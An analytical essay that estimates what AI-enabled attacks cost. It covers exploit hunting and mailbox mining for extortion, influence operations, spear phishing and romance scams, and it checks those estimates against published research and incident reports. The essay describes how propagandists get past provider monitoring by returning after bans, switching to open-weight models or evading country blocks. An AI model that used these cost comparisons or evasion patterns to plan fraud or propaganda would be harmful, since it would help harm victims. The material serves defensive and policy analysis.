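# Estimating what AI-enabled attacks cost, and checking the estimates against real incidents

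## What an attacker's cost curve is and how it is built

An attacker cost curve plots what an attack costs the attacker against something that changes that cost, such as the success rate the attacker wants, the number of targets, the ability of the AI model used, or the date. Security analysts use these curves to judge which attacks are worth an attacker's money and effort. Interest in them has grown since large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, began doing work that attackers used to do themselves or pay others to do, such as writing fraudulent emails or searching programs for flaws. AI developers and governments want to know whether cheaper attacks lead to more attacks, partly because some of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards.

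Two forms of the curve are common. One plots cost against success rate at a given date, so a defender can see how much more an attacker must spend to raise the chance of success from 50% to near certainty. The other plots the cost of a given result, such as one successful break-in, over time. Analysts use it to estimate when an attack that loses money today will become profitable.

### From one attempt to one success

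The calculation starts with a single attempt. An attacker who rents a commercial model pays its API cost, the provider's charge for use through a programming interface. Providers bill this by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. To this the attacker adds human labor (choosing targets, checking what the model produced, dealing with victims, moving the money) and then tools and infrastructure, such as servers, fake accounts and stolen passwords. Since many attempts fail, the total has to cover the failures too:

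cost per success = (model use + labor + tools and infrastructure) / probability of success

Suppose each attempt uses $10 of tokens and $40 of human checking, and 2% of attempts succeed. An attempt then costs $50, and a success costs $2,500 on average ($50 / 0.02). If tokens become ten times cheaper, an attempt costs $41 and a success costs $2,050. Even if tokens were free, a success would cost $2,000, because the attacker would still have to pay for the checking. An estimate based on tokens alone would put the cost of a success at $500 before the price drop and $50 after it.

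Labor substitution, replacing human work in an attack with a model's work, changes the result far more than cheaper tokens do. If $1 of extra tokens replaces the $40 checker and the success rate stays the same, each success costs $550. A higher success rate also matters more than cheaper tokens here, since going from 2% to 4% at the original prices halves the cost per success to $1,250.

These are marginal costs, the amounts that one more attempt adds. Fixed costs stay the same regardless of the number of attempts. If the attacker spends $10,000 building the system and then makes 1,000 attempts, the fixed cost adds $10 to each attempt and $500 to each success. If the attacker makes only 100 attempts, it adds $5,000 to each success. Published estimates often include only marginal costs, which makes a first attack look cheaper than it is.

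Detection risk is the chance that someone identifies the attacker, multiplied by what the attacker then loses. The loss may be a closed account or a prison sentence. If one attempt in a thousand ends in a loss of $20,000, that adds $20 to every attempt, twice the token bill. Delay matters as well. The longer the time to payoff, meaning the gap between starting to spend and collecting the proceeds, the less those proceeds are worth to someone who could have used the money or the time elsewhere. With all the terms in place, the smallest payoff at which the attack covers its expected cost is:

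break-even value = (1 + r)^t × (F/n + M + L + T + D) / p

F is the fixed cost, n the number of attempts, M model use, L labor, T tools and infrastructure, D the detection risk per attempt, p the probability of success, r the yearly return the attacker wants and t the number of years the attacker waits. In the example, with the $10,000 system spread over 1,000 attempts, each attempt costs $80 and each success costs $4,000. If the attacker waits a year and wants a 20% return, the break-even value is $4,800, nearly double the $2,500 of the simple version. The formula is still rough. For example, it treats every cost as if it came at the start, which gives too much weight to a prison term that begins years later.

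The cost curve shows how the chance of success rises as the attacker pays for more tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At $50 a try and a 2% chance of success per try, 50 tries cost $2,500 and give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance costs about $7,500, and a 99% chance about $11,400.

*Failure got cheap*, a blog essay from August 2026, treats the number of attempts an attacker can afford as the term missing from earlier models, and raises two problems with this arithmetic. Attempts are often not independent, because an attacker learns from each one, so later attempts can be much more likely to succeed. An attack is also usually a chain of steps whose probabilities multiply. An attack with ten steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 35% of the time, and if one step is impossible,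 the attack fails however many times it is tried. The bottleneck step is the one that limits how many attacks an attacker can complete, however cheap the other steps become. Much of the disagreement about AI and attack costs is about whether a model has made the bottleneck step cheaper or only the steps around it.

### Crime as a choice, and attacks as trees

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. The number of offenses depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable that includes the income available from legal work and from other crimes. Becker calculated the cost of a prison term as the discounted sum of lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption.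 The same sentence therefore costs a well-paid programmer more than it costs someone with few prospects.

A cheaper attack attracts only the people for whom it now beats their alternatives, and they may prefer another crime if that becomes cheaper at the same time. So a given fall in cost does not produce a fixed rise in attempts. The detection term, which multiplies the chance of a loss by its size, treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 the same as a 10% chance of losing $10,000. But the studies of serious crimes that Becker cited found that the probability of conviction usually deterred offenders more than the severity of punishment did. On that evidence, the 10% chance would deter more people.

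In 1999, the security specialist Bruce Schneier brought similar reasoning into computer security with attack trees, which he adapted from methods engineers used to study faults in critical systems. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, and the branches are ways of reaching it. The attacker needs only one route at an "or" branch but must complete every step at an "and" branch.

Early attack trees usually carried one number at a time, such as cost or required skill. *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Buldas, Laud and colleagues, 2006) combined cost, success probability, gain, and the chance and size of penalties. At an "and" branch, where every step is required, the costs add and the probabilities multiply. At an "or" branch, where any one route is enough, the attacker picks the route with the best expected outcome. The paper's main example is a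 rival firm that steals a company's source code by bribing a programmer, hiring a hacker or hiring a burglar. Whichever route the rival takes, it must still pay to turn the code into a product, so a cheaper hacker reduces only part of the total cost.

They also work through a case with numbers. An attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of gaining $150,000. After a success there is a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty, and after a failure a 10% chance of a $10,000 penalty. The expected outcome is:

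−14,000 + 0.1 × (150,000 − 2,000) − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100

A rational attacker would not attack. But if the attack cost 1% less, the attacker would expect to gain $40, and the prediction would reverse. Real estimates of attack costs are far less precise than that, so a forecast that an attack is "just unprofitable" deserves little confidence. Buldas and colleagues also concede that terrorism fits the model poorly, since the attacker's gain is hard to express in money.

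### Small targets and tailored attacks

The most direct application of this economics to language models came in May 2025. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, used what they call a toy model of a criminal group that wants money. An exploit here is a working method of using a software flaw to attack someone:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit)

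The formula has no separate terms for detection or delay, and its profit figure must already be net of any cost of collecting from each victim. It is useful for showing how fixed costs affect the choice of target. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit takes about as much work for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million, except that well-tested software is harder to exploit. An attacker who must spend $1,000 up front and expects to make 25 cents per user needs 4,000 users to break even. If a model does the same job for $10, 40 users are enough. The authors therefore expect cheap models to expose the "long tail" of obscure programs, which human attackers have mostly ignored.

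To test this, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The run cost $270. The model flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them highly severe. Model use therefore cost $90 per highly severe flaw, but this leaves out the researchers' time, since they confirmed the flaws by hand and did not price that work. They judged the attack uneconomic at the time because the average reward for reporting a flaw of this type was $501, and that was at companies with millions of users. They expected models to take over the checking eventually, and their whole forecast depends on this, as the $40 checker in the earlier example shows.

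The other half of the argument is that a model could raise the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware locks everyone's files and demands payment to unlock them, because studying each victim would take too much human time. A model could read the files on each machine and find what that person would pay most to protect.

Carlini and colleagues simulated stolen mail with about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool for spotting sensitive data cost $1.50 to run over the collection. It found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its finds were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The most cost-efficient models cost $60 to $100 to run. They calculated that the model is worth its price once a password is worth more than $0.40, or a credit card number more than $4.48.

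The comparison weighs the extra cost against the extra finds, so it is the right sort of marginal calculation. It assumes that weeding out false finds costs nothing. Including that cost would probably strengthen the case for the model, since a much larger share of the older tool's finds were wrong. A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that people emailed passwords far more often in Enron's day, so the 40-cent figure probably does not apply to a modern mailbox. The figure also excludes the cost of breaking in and of turning a password into money.

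Finding material for blackmail was more expensive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given all the mail each employee had sent or received, correctly identified one who was having an affair with a coworker. Running that model over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, and cheaper models could not find such material reliably.

The authors also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, since if 10% of attempted exploits fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This is fair when a failed attempt goes unnoticed, but a failure that alerts the victim or gets an account closed adds a further cost, as in the attack-tree calculation. They conclude that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but that this would change because models get cheaper and "humans do not get cheaper over time". An extortion campaign that came to light later in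 2025 resembles part of this forecast.

### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

How soon such attacks become profitable depends on how fast AI prices fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months.

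The cost of a capability falls fastest when it is new, by about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. An estimate made with the newest model therefore goes out of date within months, while one for an older capability lasts longer.

Other measurements differ a good deal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found anything from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. (Carlini and colleagues quote that range as a total over three years, which understates it.)

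The choice between these rates matters less when people do part of the work. The table applies two of them to the attempt with $10 of tokens and compares the result with an attack that needs no human. The success rate is 2% in every case.

| Cost per success | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 of human checking, tokens fall 5-fold a year | $2,500 | $2,100 | $2,020 |
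| $40 of human checking, tokens fall 13-fold a year | $2,500 | $2,038 | $2,003 |
| No human checking, tokens fall 13-fold a year | $500 | $38 | $3 |

If a human has to do the checking, the cost curve flattens within a year at either rate of price decline, but if no human is needed, it keeps falling. Whether a model can replace the human checker is therefore a bigger uncertainty than exactly how fast prices fall.

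Benchmark prices also may not carry over to attacks. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and say their numbers are not exact. Unlike an exam question, which has a known answer and a fixed length, a break-in may need long runs, repeated tries and someone to confirm that it worked. The costs of these need not fall at the same rate as benchmark prices.

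### What it would take to check an estimate

A cost curve describes what an attacker could do for a given sum. To find out whether it predicts what attackers do, an analyst needs a dated prediction, an outcome that outsiders can observe, and some way to tell whether the attackers used AI. For example, an analyst could test the prediction that "by the end of next year, at least a tenth of reported ransom demands will quote the victim's private messages", but "tailored extortion will become profitable in the near future" is too vague to be proved wrong. Counting those ransom demands would still not show whether a person or an AI had read the messages.

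The analyst also needs a baseline, meaning the number, success rate and harm of attacks without AI. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or volume that AI brings over that baseline. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea, marginal risk, for threats that AI creates or amplifies beyond traditional methods. It grades each step of an attack on a scale that runs from no demonstrated effect, through research papers and early real cases, to large-scale use. The scale helps sort evidence, but it measures how widely attackers use AI rather than how much they gain from it. For example, criminals might all use a model to write their emails without stealing more than before.

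Expected harm is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success does $5,000 of damage, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. Suppose AI then halves the cost of an attempt without changing the success rate or the damage per success. The expected harm stays at $100,000 if attackers make the same number of attempts, but rises to $300,000 if they make three times as many. A cost curve alone is not enough to predict which will happen.

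Each available dataset supplies part of what a test needs. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026 in which a source stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. It grades 146 of them as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. The yearly count rose from 5 in 2023 to 177 in 2026. But because these are counts of published reports, greater interest in AI attacks could raise them even if attackers had changed nothing. The database also has no matching count of attacks without AI.

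Surveys avoid the dependence on published reports. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos from June and September 2026, after Anthropic had released its powerful model Claude Fable 5. He found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who experienced a cyber incident. This comparison measures a real outcome against a baseline, and it counts against any forecast of an immediate wave of attacks on ordinary people. However, it covers only about three months, and a poll of adults would miss most attacks on companies.

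Other data series, such as counts of disclosed software flaws, don't measure attacks. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 severe flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. The rise followed a program that gave selected organizations access to the model. The increase is good evidence that finding flaws had become easier, but defenders who find and report flaws raise the count as much as attackers would.

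*Failure got cheap* goes further and argues that when AI ability jumps within a year, past attack rates no longer reflect current conditions. That is a good reason not to project old rates forward, but a test still needs them, because we can't tell how much AI has added without a record of what attackers managed before.

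## Propaganda: writers' wages against model prices

An influence operation is a covert campaign to sway public opinion, usually through fake accounts, fake news sites or planted articles. Language models can now do much of the writing. Participants at a 2020 workshop disagreed about whether people might still be cheaper than GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was an early explicit attempt to estimate how using language models changes the cost. It covers only the cost of producing short social media posts, not the cost of running fake accounts or getting people to read the posts.

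### What a post costs to write

Musser took wages and quotas from press reports on two Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, known for its campaign during the 2016 US election, advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at about $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. It expected staff who ran Twitter accounts to post five or six times an hour. Cyber Front Z, a later operation with apparent links to the agency, offered an undercover reporter $1.41 to $2.78 an hour in 2022 and expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour.

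The cost of a post is the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour. Musser varied the two independently, with wages from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. The resulting cost per post ranges from $0.06 to $1.91, with a mean of $0.44.

That mean fits neither operation well. Dividing each operation's wages by its own quota gives $0.06 to $0.14 per Cyber Front Z comment and $0.46 to $1.91 per Internet Research Agency tweet. A propagandist who pays writers $0.06 a post has much less to gain from AI than the mean suggests.

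Musser assumed a post takes about 40 tokens. In June 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, cost $0.00006 a token, and a model from the company Cohere cost a quarter of that, so a post cost $0.0006 to $0.0024. Musser raised the upper limit to $0.024 to allow for propagandists who run a model less efficiently on their own computers. Even at that price, a fully automated post costs less than the cheapest human-written one. With average values, full automation pays back its setup cost after about 2.3 posts per dollar of setup.

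### When a reviewer beats a writer

Musser expected most campaigns to keep a person checking the posts. A reviewer working with a language model is cheaper than a writer when:

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

w is the hourly wage, and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. α is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and review a post than write one. IC is the inference cost, or the cost of running the model for one post, and p is the share of the model's posts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. The left side is the cost per success, where a success is a usable post.

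Suppose a human-written post costs $0.44, reviewing is four times faster than writing, half the model's posts are usable and inference costs $0.01 per post. Reviewing a post then costs $0.11, or $0.12 with inference. Each usable post takes two attempts on average, so it costs $0.24, a saving of 45%. If only a quarter of the posts were usable, each would cost $0.48, and the human writer would be cheaper. Because inference costs so little, the model saves money roughly when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing and p is the share of posts that are usable.

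Nobody had measured α for propaganda, so Musser borrowed figures from studies of programmers using AI assistants and sampled values from 2 to 10. This uncertainty accounts for most of the spread in the break-even point. On average, the reviewer becomes cheaper than a writer once about 25% of the model's posts are usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%.

Savings reach about 70% with a highly reliable model. If 75% of the model's output is usable, a campaign of 10 million posts saves $3 million on average, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Campaigns that large do occur. Musser estimated from Twitter's partial data releases that actors linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021, and actors linked to Turkey about 15 million.

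Few states would gain by training their own model. Musser compared training a model from scratch for $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, with spending $600 to adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. All of the first model's posts would be usable, compared with 85% of the second's. Training from scratch is cheaper only beyond about 410 million posts. The Chinese government produces an estimated 448 million comments a year, but scattered officials write them, so no single office would recover the investment. A better free model might also appear before the investment paid off.

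### What monitoring adds, and where it stops

A company that sells access to its model can watch for propaganda and ban the accounts responsible. Musser assumed that a banned propagandist comes back after half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, which costs $6.84 on average. If P is that penalty and λ the chance of detection per output, the cost of a usable post becomes:

(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

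Discarded posts also risk detection, because the provider can see them. In the example above, a 1% chance of detection raises the cost of a usable post from $0.24 to $0.38, and at about 1.5% the model costs as much as the human writer. For a model with 75% usable output, Musser estimated that the provider would need to catch 4% of outputs to make the propagandist give up on it. Detection rates below about 0.1% have little effect on the cost.

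All this assumes that human writers are the only alternative. Suppose an open-weight model produces usable posts 45% of the time, against 50% for the commercial one. A usable post from it costs about $0.27, so bans can add less than three cents a post before the propagandist switches. Without the open-weight model, they could have added 20 cents. Over 10 million posts, Musser put the most that monitoring could cost a propagandist at between just under $1 million and $3.5 million if no open model exists. The figure falls below $250,000 if an open model performs 90% as well and both produce usable posts more than half the time. (Elsewhere Musser gives $740,000 for an open model with 70% usable output. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives about $100,000 at average values if the commercial model manages 75%.)

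Later cases mostly support this reasoning. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after the company first reported on it and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's reports also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models.

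But propagandists do not always choose the cheapest tool. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users in China who got around the company's block on their country to write posts with ChatGPT, although they could have run Chinese models instead. OpenAI could not tell why. Musser had already suggested that propagandists might settle for whatever tool is easiest to use.

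The penalty in Musser's formula is also only lost working time, and doesn't include the risk of arrest that some other kinds of attacker face. Even that penalty may be too high, because exposure can benefit some contractors. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm behind a campaign that imitated the websites of well-known news outlets. They concluded that the agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

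### What today's token prices change

Musser's prices are more than three years old. If the price of GPT-4-level ability has fallen fivefold a year, near the low end of published estimates, it fell about 280-fold between June 2023 and December 2026. A 40-token post would then cost about $0.00001. A current model might use more tokens to read a whole discussion and reason before replying, but 2,000 tokens would still cost only $0.0004. These figures are extrapolated from benchmark prices, and a propagandist who wants the newest model will pay more. Setting the inference cost to zero shows the most that cheaper tokens could change the estimate.

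| | June 2023 prices | Tokens almost free |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a usable post in the example, with a reviewer | $0.24 | $0.22 |
| Average share of posts that must be usable to beat a writer | about 25% | about 20% |
| Average saving when 75% of posts are usable | about 67% | about 73% |
| GPT-4-level tokens for 10 million posts, with no reviewer | $24,000 | about $90 |

Musser's conclusions hardly change as long as a person checks every post. Paying people to write 10 million posts would cost $4.4 million at the average rate, so full automation was already far cheaper. Training a model from scratch is no easier to justify either, because the free alternatives have also become cheaper to run.

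The conclusion about monitoring changes if software also checks the posts. Discarded posts then cost almost nothing, so it hardly matters that an open-weight model produces more of them. Ignoring setup costs, even an occasional ban would make the open-weight model the cheaper choice. This depends on operators being willing to publish posts that no human has checked.

### What operations did with AI

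At least one operator seems to have been willing to publish a model's output without reviewing it. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. Some published articles still contained the model's notes, including one that the text favored Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. A reviewer would probably have removed these notes.

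After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before, and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. The two sets were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible.

This is good evidence that AI let the site publish more without a loss of quality, although Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the site around the same time. It is weaker evidence for the savings Musser estimated, because the researchers did not know what the articles cost, and the AI had replaced copying and pasting, which is cheaper than writing. The operators may even have paid more per article to get original text and control its slant.

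A comparison of writers and models can miss a third option, which is copying existing text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's website, but OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

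Other operations kept human writers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that people in the region produced much of the center's published material, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This also saves labor, but Musser's formula does not cover that kind of office work.

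OpenAI's reports describe only people who used its products and got caught. They show that propagandists use AI in many ways, but they can't show how common each use is, and they will tend to miss operations that run open-weight models on their own machines.

### How much of the budget goes on writing

Leaked documents suggest that writing is often a small part of an operation's spending. The Internet Research Agency's estimated budget for 2014 was $10 million, with half set aside for cash payments that were probably salaries. Even if all those payments went to writers, cutting writing costs by 70% would reduce the total by only 35%.

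The Social Design Agency produced 39,899 pieces of content in the first four months of 2024, according to Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog. If every piece had been a short post at Musser's average price, writing them by hand would have cost about $17,600. The real figure was probably higher, because the total includes articles and videos. But advertising cost far more. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used leaked screenshots and CheckFirst's own records of the ads to estimate that the agency's Facebook ads in the European Union earned Meta, Facebook's owner, at least $338,000 and produced about 123,000 clicks. That is about $2.75 a click, roughly the price of six handwritten posts.

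Chinese operations also seem to employ many people for work other than writing. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described 300 operators in a single province, who would cost about $68,000 a month at the lowest Russian wage in Musser's range. The same user said that one unit had made over 50,000 posts. Writing those by hand would cost $22,000 at Musser's average. The two figures may not cover the same team or period, and both come from reports meant to impress superiors. Still, the user described monitoring critics, filing false complaints against their accounts and pressuring their families, and making posts cheaper would do little to reduce that work.

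### Reaching an audience

Cheaper writing does not bring in readers by itself. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI helped propagandists produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

A later case comes close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large following, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. All six cost practically the same to write, so the difference in audience almost certainly came from the accounts.

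Without such accounts, posting in volume achieves little. Of the Chinese unit's 50,000 posts, fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments. If those posts count as successes, each cost at least $147 at Musser's average price for a handwritten post. A 70% saving would cut this to about $44 without reaching more people. The two Chinese groups that OpenAI reported in June 2026 also drew little or no engagement. One of them had written plans for keeping its accounts alive, with backup accounts and lifelike personas, which suggests that its operators saw the accounts as the bottleneck.

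The operations that did reach people mostly got their stories into established media. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and it gave the 2026 Latin American operation a 5, the highest rating of any it had disrupted. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that efforts to place false stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than efforts that relied on fake social media accounts.

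AI may help more with long articles than with short posts. Another operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write long articles about African politics. Many of them appeared on real African news sites under the name of Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not seem to exist. A long article takes a person much longer to write than a tweet, so AI saves more on each one, and the news sites already have readers. To price such an article, an analyst would also need to know how many submissions editors reject for each one they publish.

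## Phishing and online fraud: cheap messages and the steps after them

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link, give away a password or send money. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person. Language models make both phishing messages and propaganda cheap to write, but phishing is easier to test because researchers can send harmless imitations and count the clicks. Most published cost estimates therefore cover only the steps up to the click, but a criminal earns nothing until a victim has given up something valuable and someone has turned it into money that is safe to spend.

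### An early estimate from 2024

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-written phishing on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that their clicks would be tracked. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. The table gives the click rates and the researchers' later estimates of working time and profit for a criminal who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

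| Email | Clicked | Minutes of work per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 | −$4 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 | −$2 |
| Written by AI | 54% | 1 | $95 |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | 4.4 | $37 |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email, all for about four cents in API costs. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to do the same work by hand. Adding a human reviewer hardly helped, since two percentage points is less than one person in a group of 25. (The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so it is not a newer test.)

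The researchers estimated profit from clicks using figures they had not measured. They took a payoff of $136 per successful attack from industry estimates. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that bring in money, so they borrowed one from legitimate online marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%, a low of 0.6% and a high of 7.9%. They also estimated that building the tool cost $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time.

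The attacker recovers that cost after about 10,200 emails at the middle rate, 2,900 at the high rate and 54,100 at the low rate. Varying the borrowed rate therefore changes the break-even point by a factor of 19, while free tokens would lower the middle estimate by less than 3%.

The comparison with human writers is also lopsided. The estimate counts half an hour of expert time for every recipient, but in the experiment a single expert email went to the whole group. Spreading the half hour over 25 people turns the expert's loss of $2 an hour into a profit of about $81 an hour, close to the AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that one shared email would not work on a larger and more varied group. AI's advantage would then lie in large, varied lists of targets.

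The figure for ordinary spam has a similar problem, because a spammer writes one template and sends it to thousands of people. At a 12% click rate and the middle conversion rate, 1,000 copies would bring in about $370 for 15 minutes' work. Real spammers almost certainly earn much less, so at least one of the assumed values must be too high for ordinary fraud. The researchers expected their profit estimates to be too high, because they had left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

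### What a larger trial found

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, on 7,741 employees of a German university. Open-weight models read up to five web pages about each target and wrote a personalized email for about $0.03, including the rental price of a graphics processor. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote another 100 personalized emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The other employees received a generic email, written either by a person or by AI.

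The costs per click below include one cent per email for new web domains, since spam filters block overused ones. Both that figure and the Russian wage used to price the human writer's time come from Heiding and colleagues. Writing a generic template costs close to zero per copy.

| Email | Clicked | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | $0.01 | $0.24 |
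| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | $0.01 | $0.27 |
| Personal, written by AI | 10.0% | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| Personal, written by a person | 24.2% | $0.65 | $2.68 |

Personalization produced more clicks from the same list of people but did not lower the cost per click. The extra clicks matter to an attacker trying to get into one particular organization. A fraudster with millions of addresses could do as well or better with a template.

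Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate, but this compares different groups of people. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online. About 600 went to staff who had such information, and these staff clicked more often, at about 7% for the AI-written generic email and 5% for the human-written one. The click rate for personalized emails was about 1.5 to 2 times those rates.

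The human writer did much better than the models, although with 99 delivered emails the writer's true click rate could be from about 17% to 34%. The models also made poor use of detail. Staff with the most public information clicked on about 6% of the personal AI emails, half the rate of other staff. The researchers found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from specific facts.

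The university's warning to staff that a phishing exercise was coming probably lowered the click rates, as did the researchers' use of fairly small models. The researchers had the emails bypass the spam filter, which would normally raise the rates, but in a separate check the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails. The result is better evidence about office workers than the 54% from 2024, which came from volunteers who had told the researchers what they worked on.

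### How many clicks become money

The cost of one payment to the attacker depends on what happens after the click:

cost per payment = (e/c + h) / q

Here e is the cost of an email, c the click rate, h the cost of dealing with each person who clicks, and q the share of clicks that bring in money. The table uses the personal AI emails from the German trial, at $0.40 a click, and adds an illustrative ten minutes of work per click, which costs $0.91 at the Russian wage.

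| Share of clicks that bring in money | Emails only | Emails and ten minutes of work | Free emails and ten minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $67 | $219 | $152 |
| 2.35% | $17 | $56 | $39 |
| 7.9% | $5 | $17 | $12 |

At the lowest rate, where 0.6% of clicks lead to a payment, an attacker with a payoff of $136 loses money even if the emails are free. Raising that rate to 2.35% cuts the attacker's cost per payment by about three quarters, while making the emails free cuts it by only 30%.

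None of these trials measured q. Researchers can't ethically steal from their participants, and even testing real attacks on individuals is difficult. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites such ethical concerns as the reason for asking people to rate how suspicious AI-written emails looked instead. Many emails in the German trial were also about conferences or research collaborations, and someone who clicks on a conference invitation is still several steps away from making a bank transfer.

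### Scams that need a conversation

In romance-baiting scams, a scammer spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text, then persuades the victim to invest through a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and chatted with them. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the organization.

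The researchers then tested whether AI could do the chatting. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human. One was actually an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18% (about four) for the human.

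This is reasonable evidence that AI can build trust over several days, but weak evidence that it beats real scammers. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a scammer's targets can stop replying at any time. Agreeing to install a free app is much easier than agreeing to hand over savings, so 46% is not an estimate of q.

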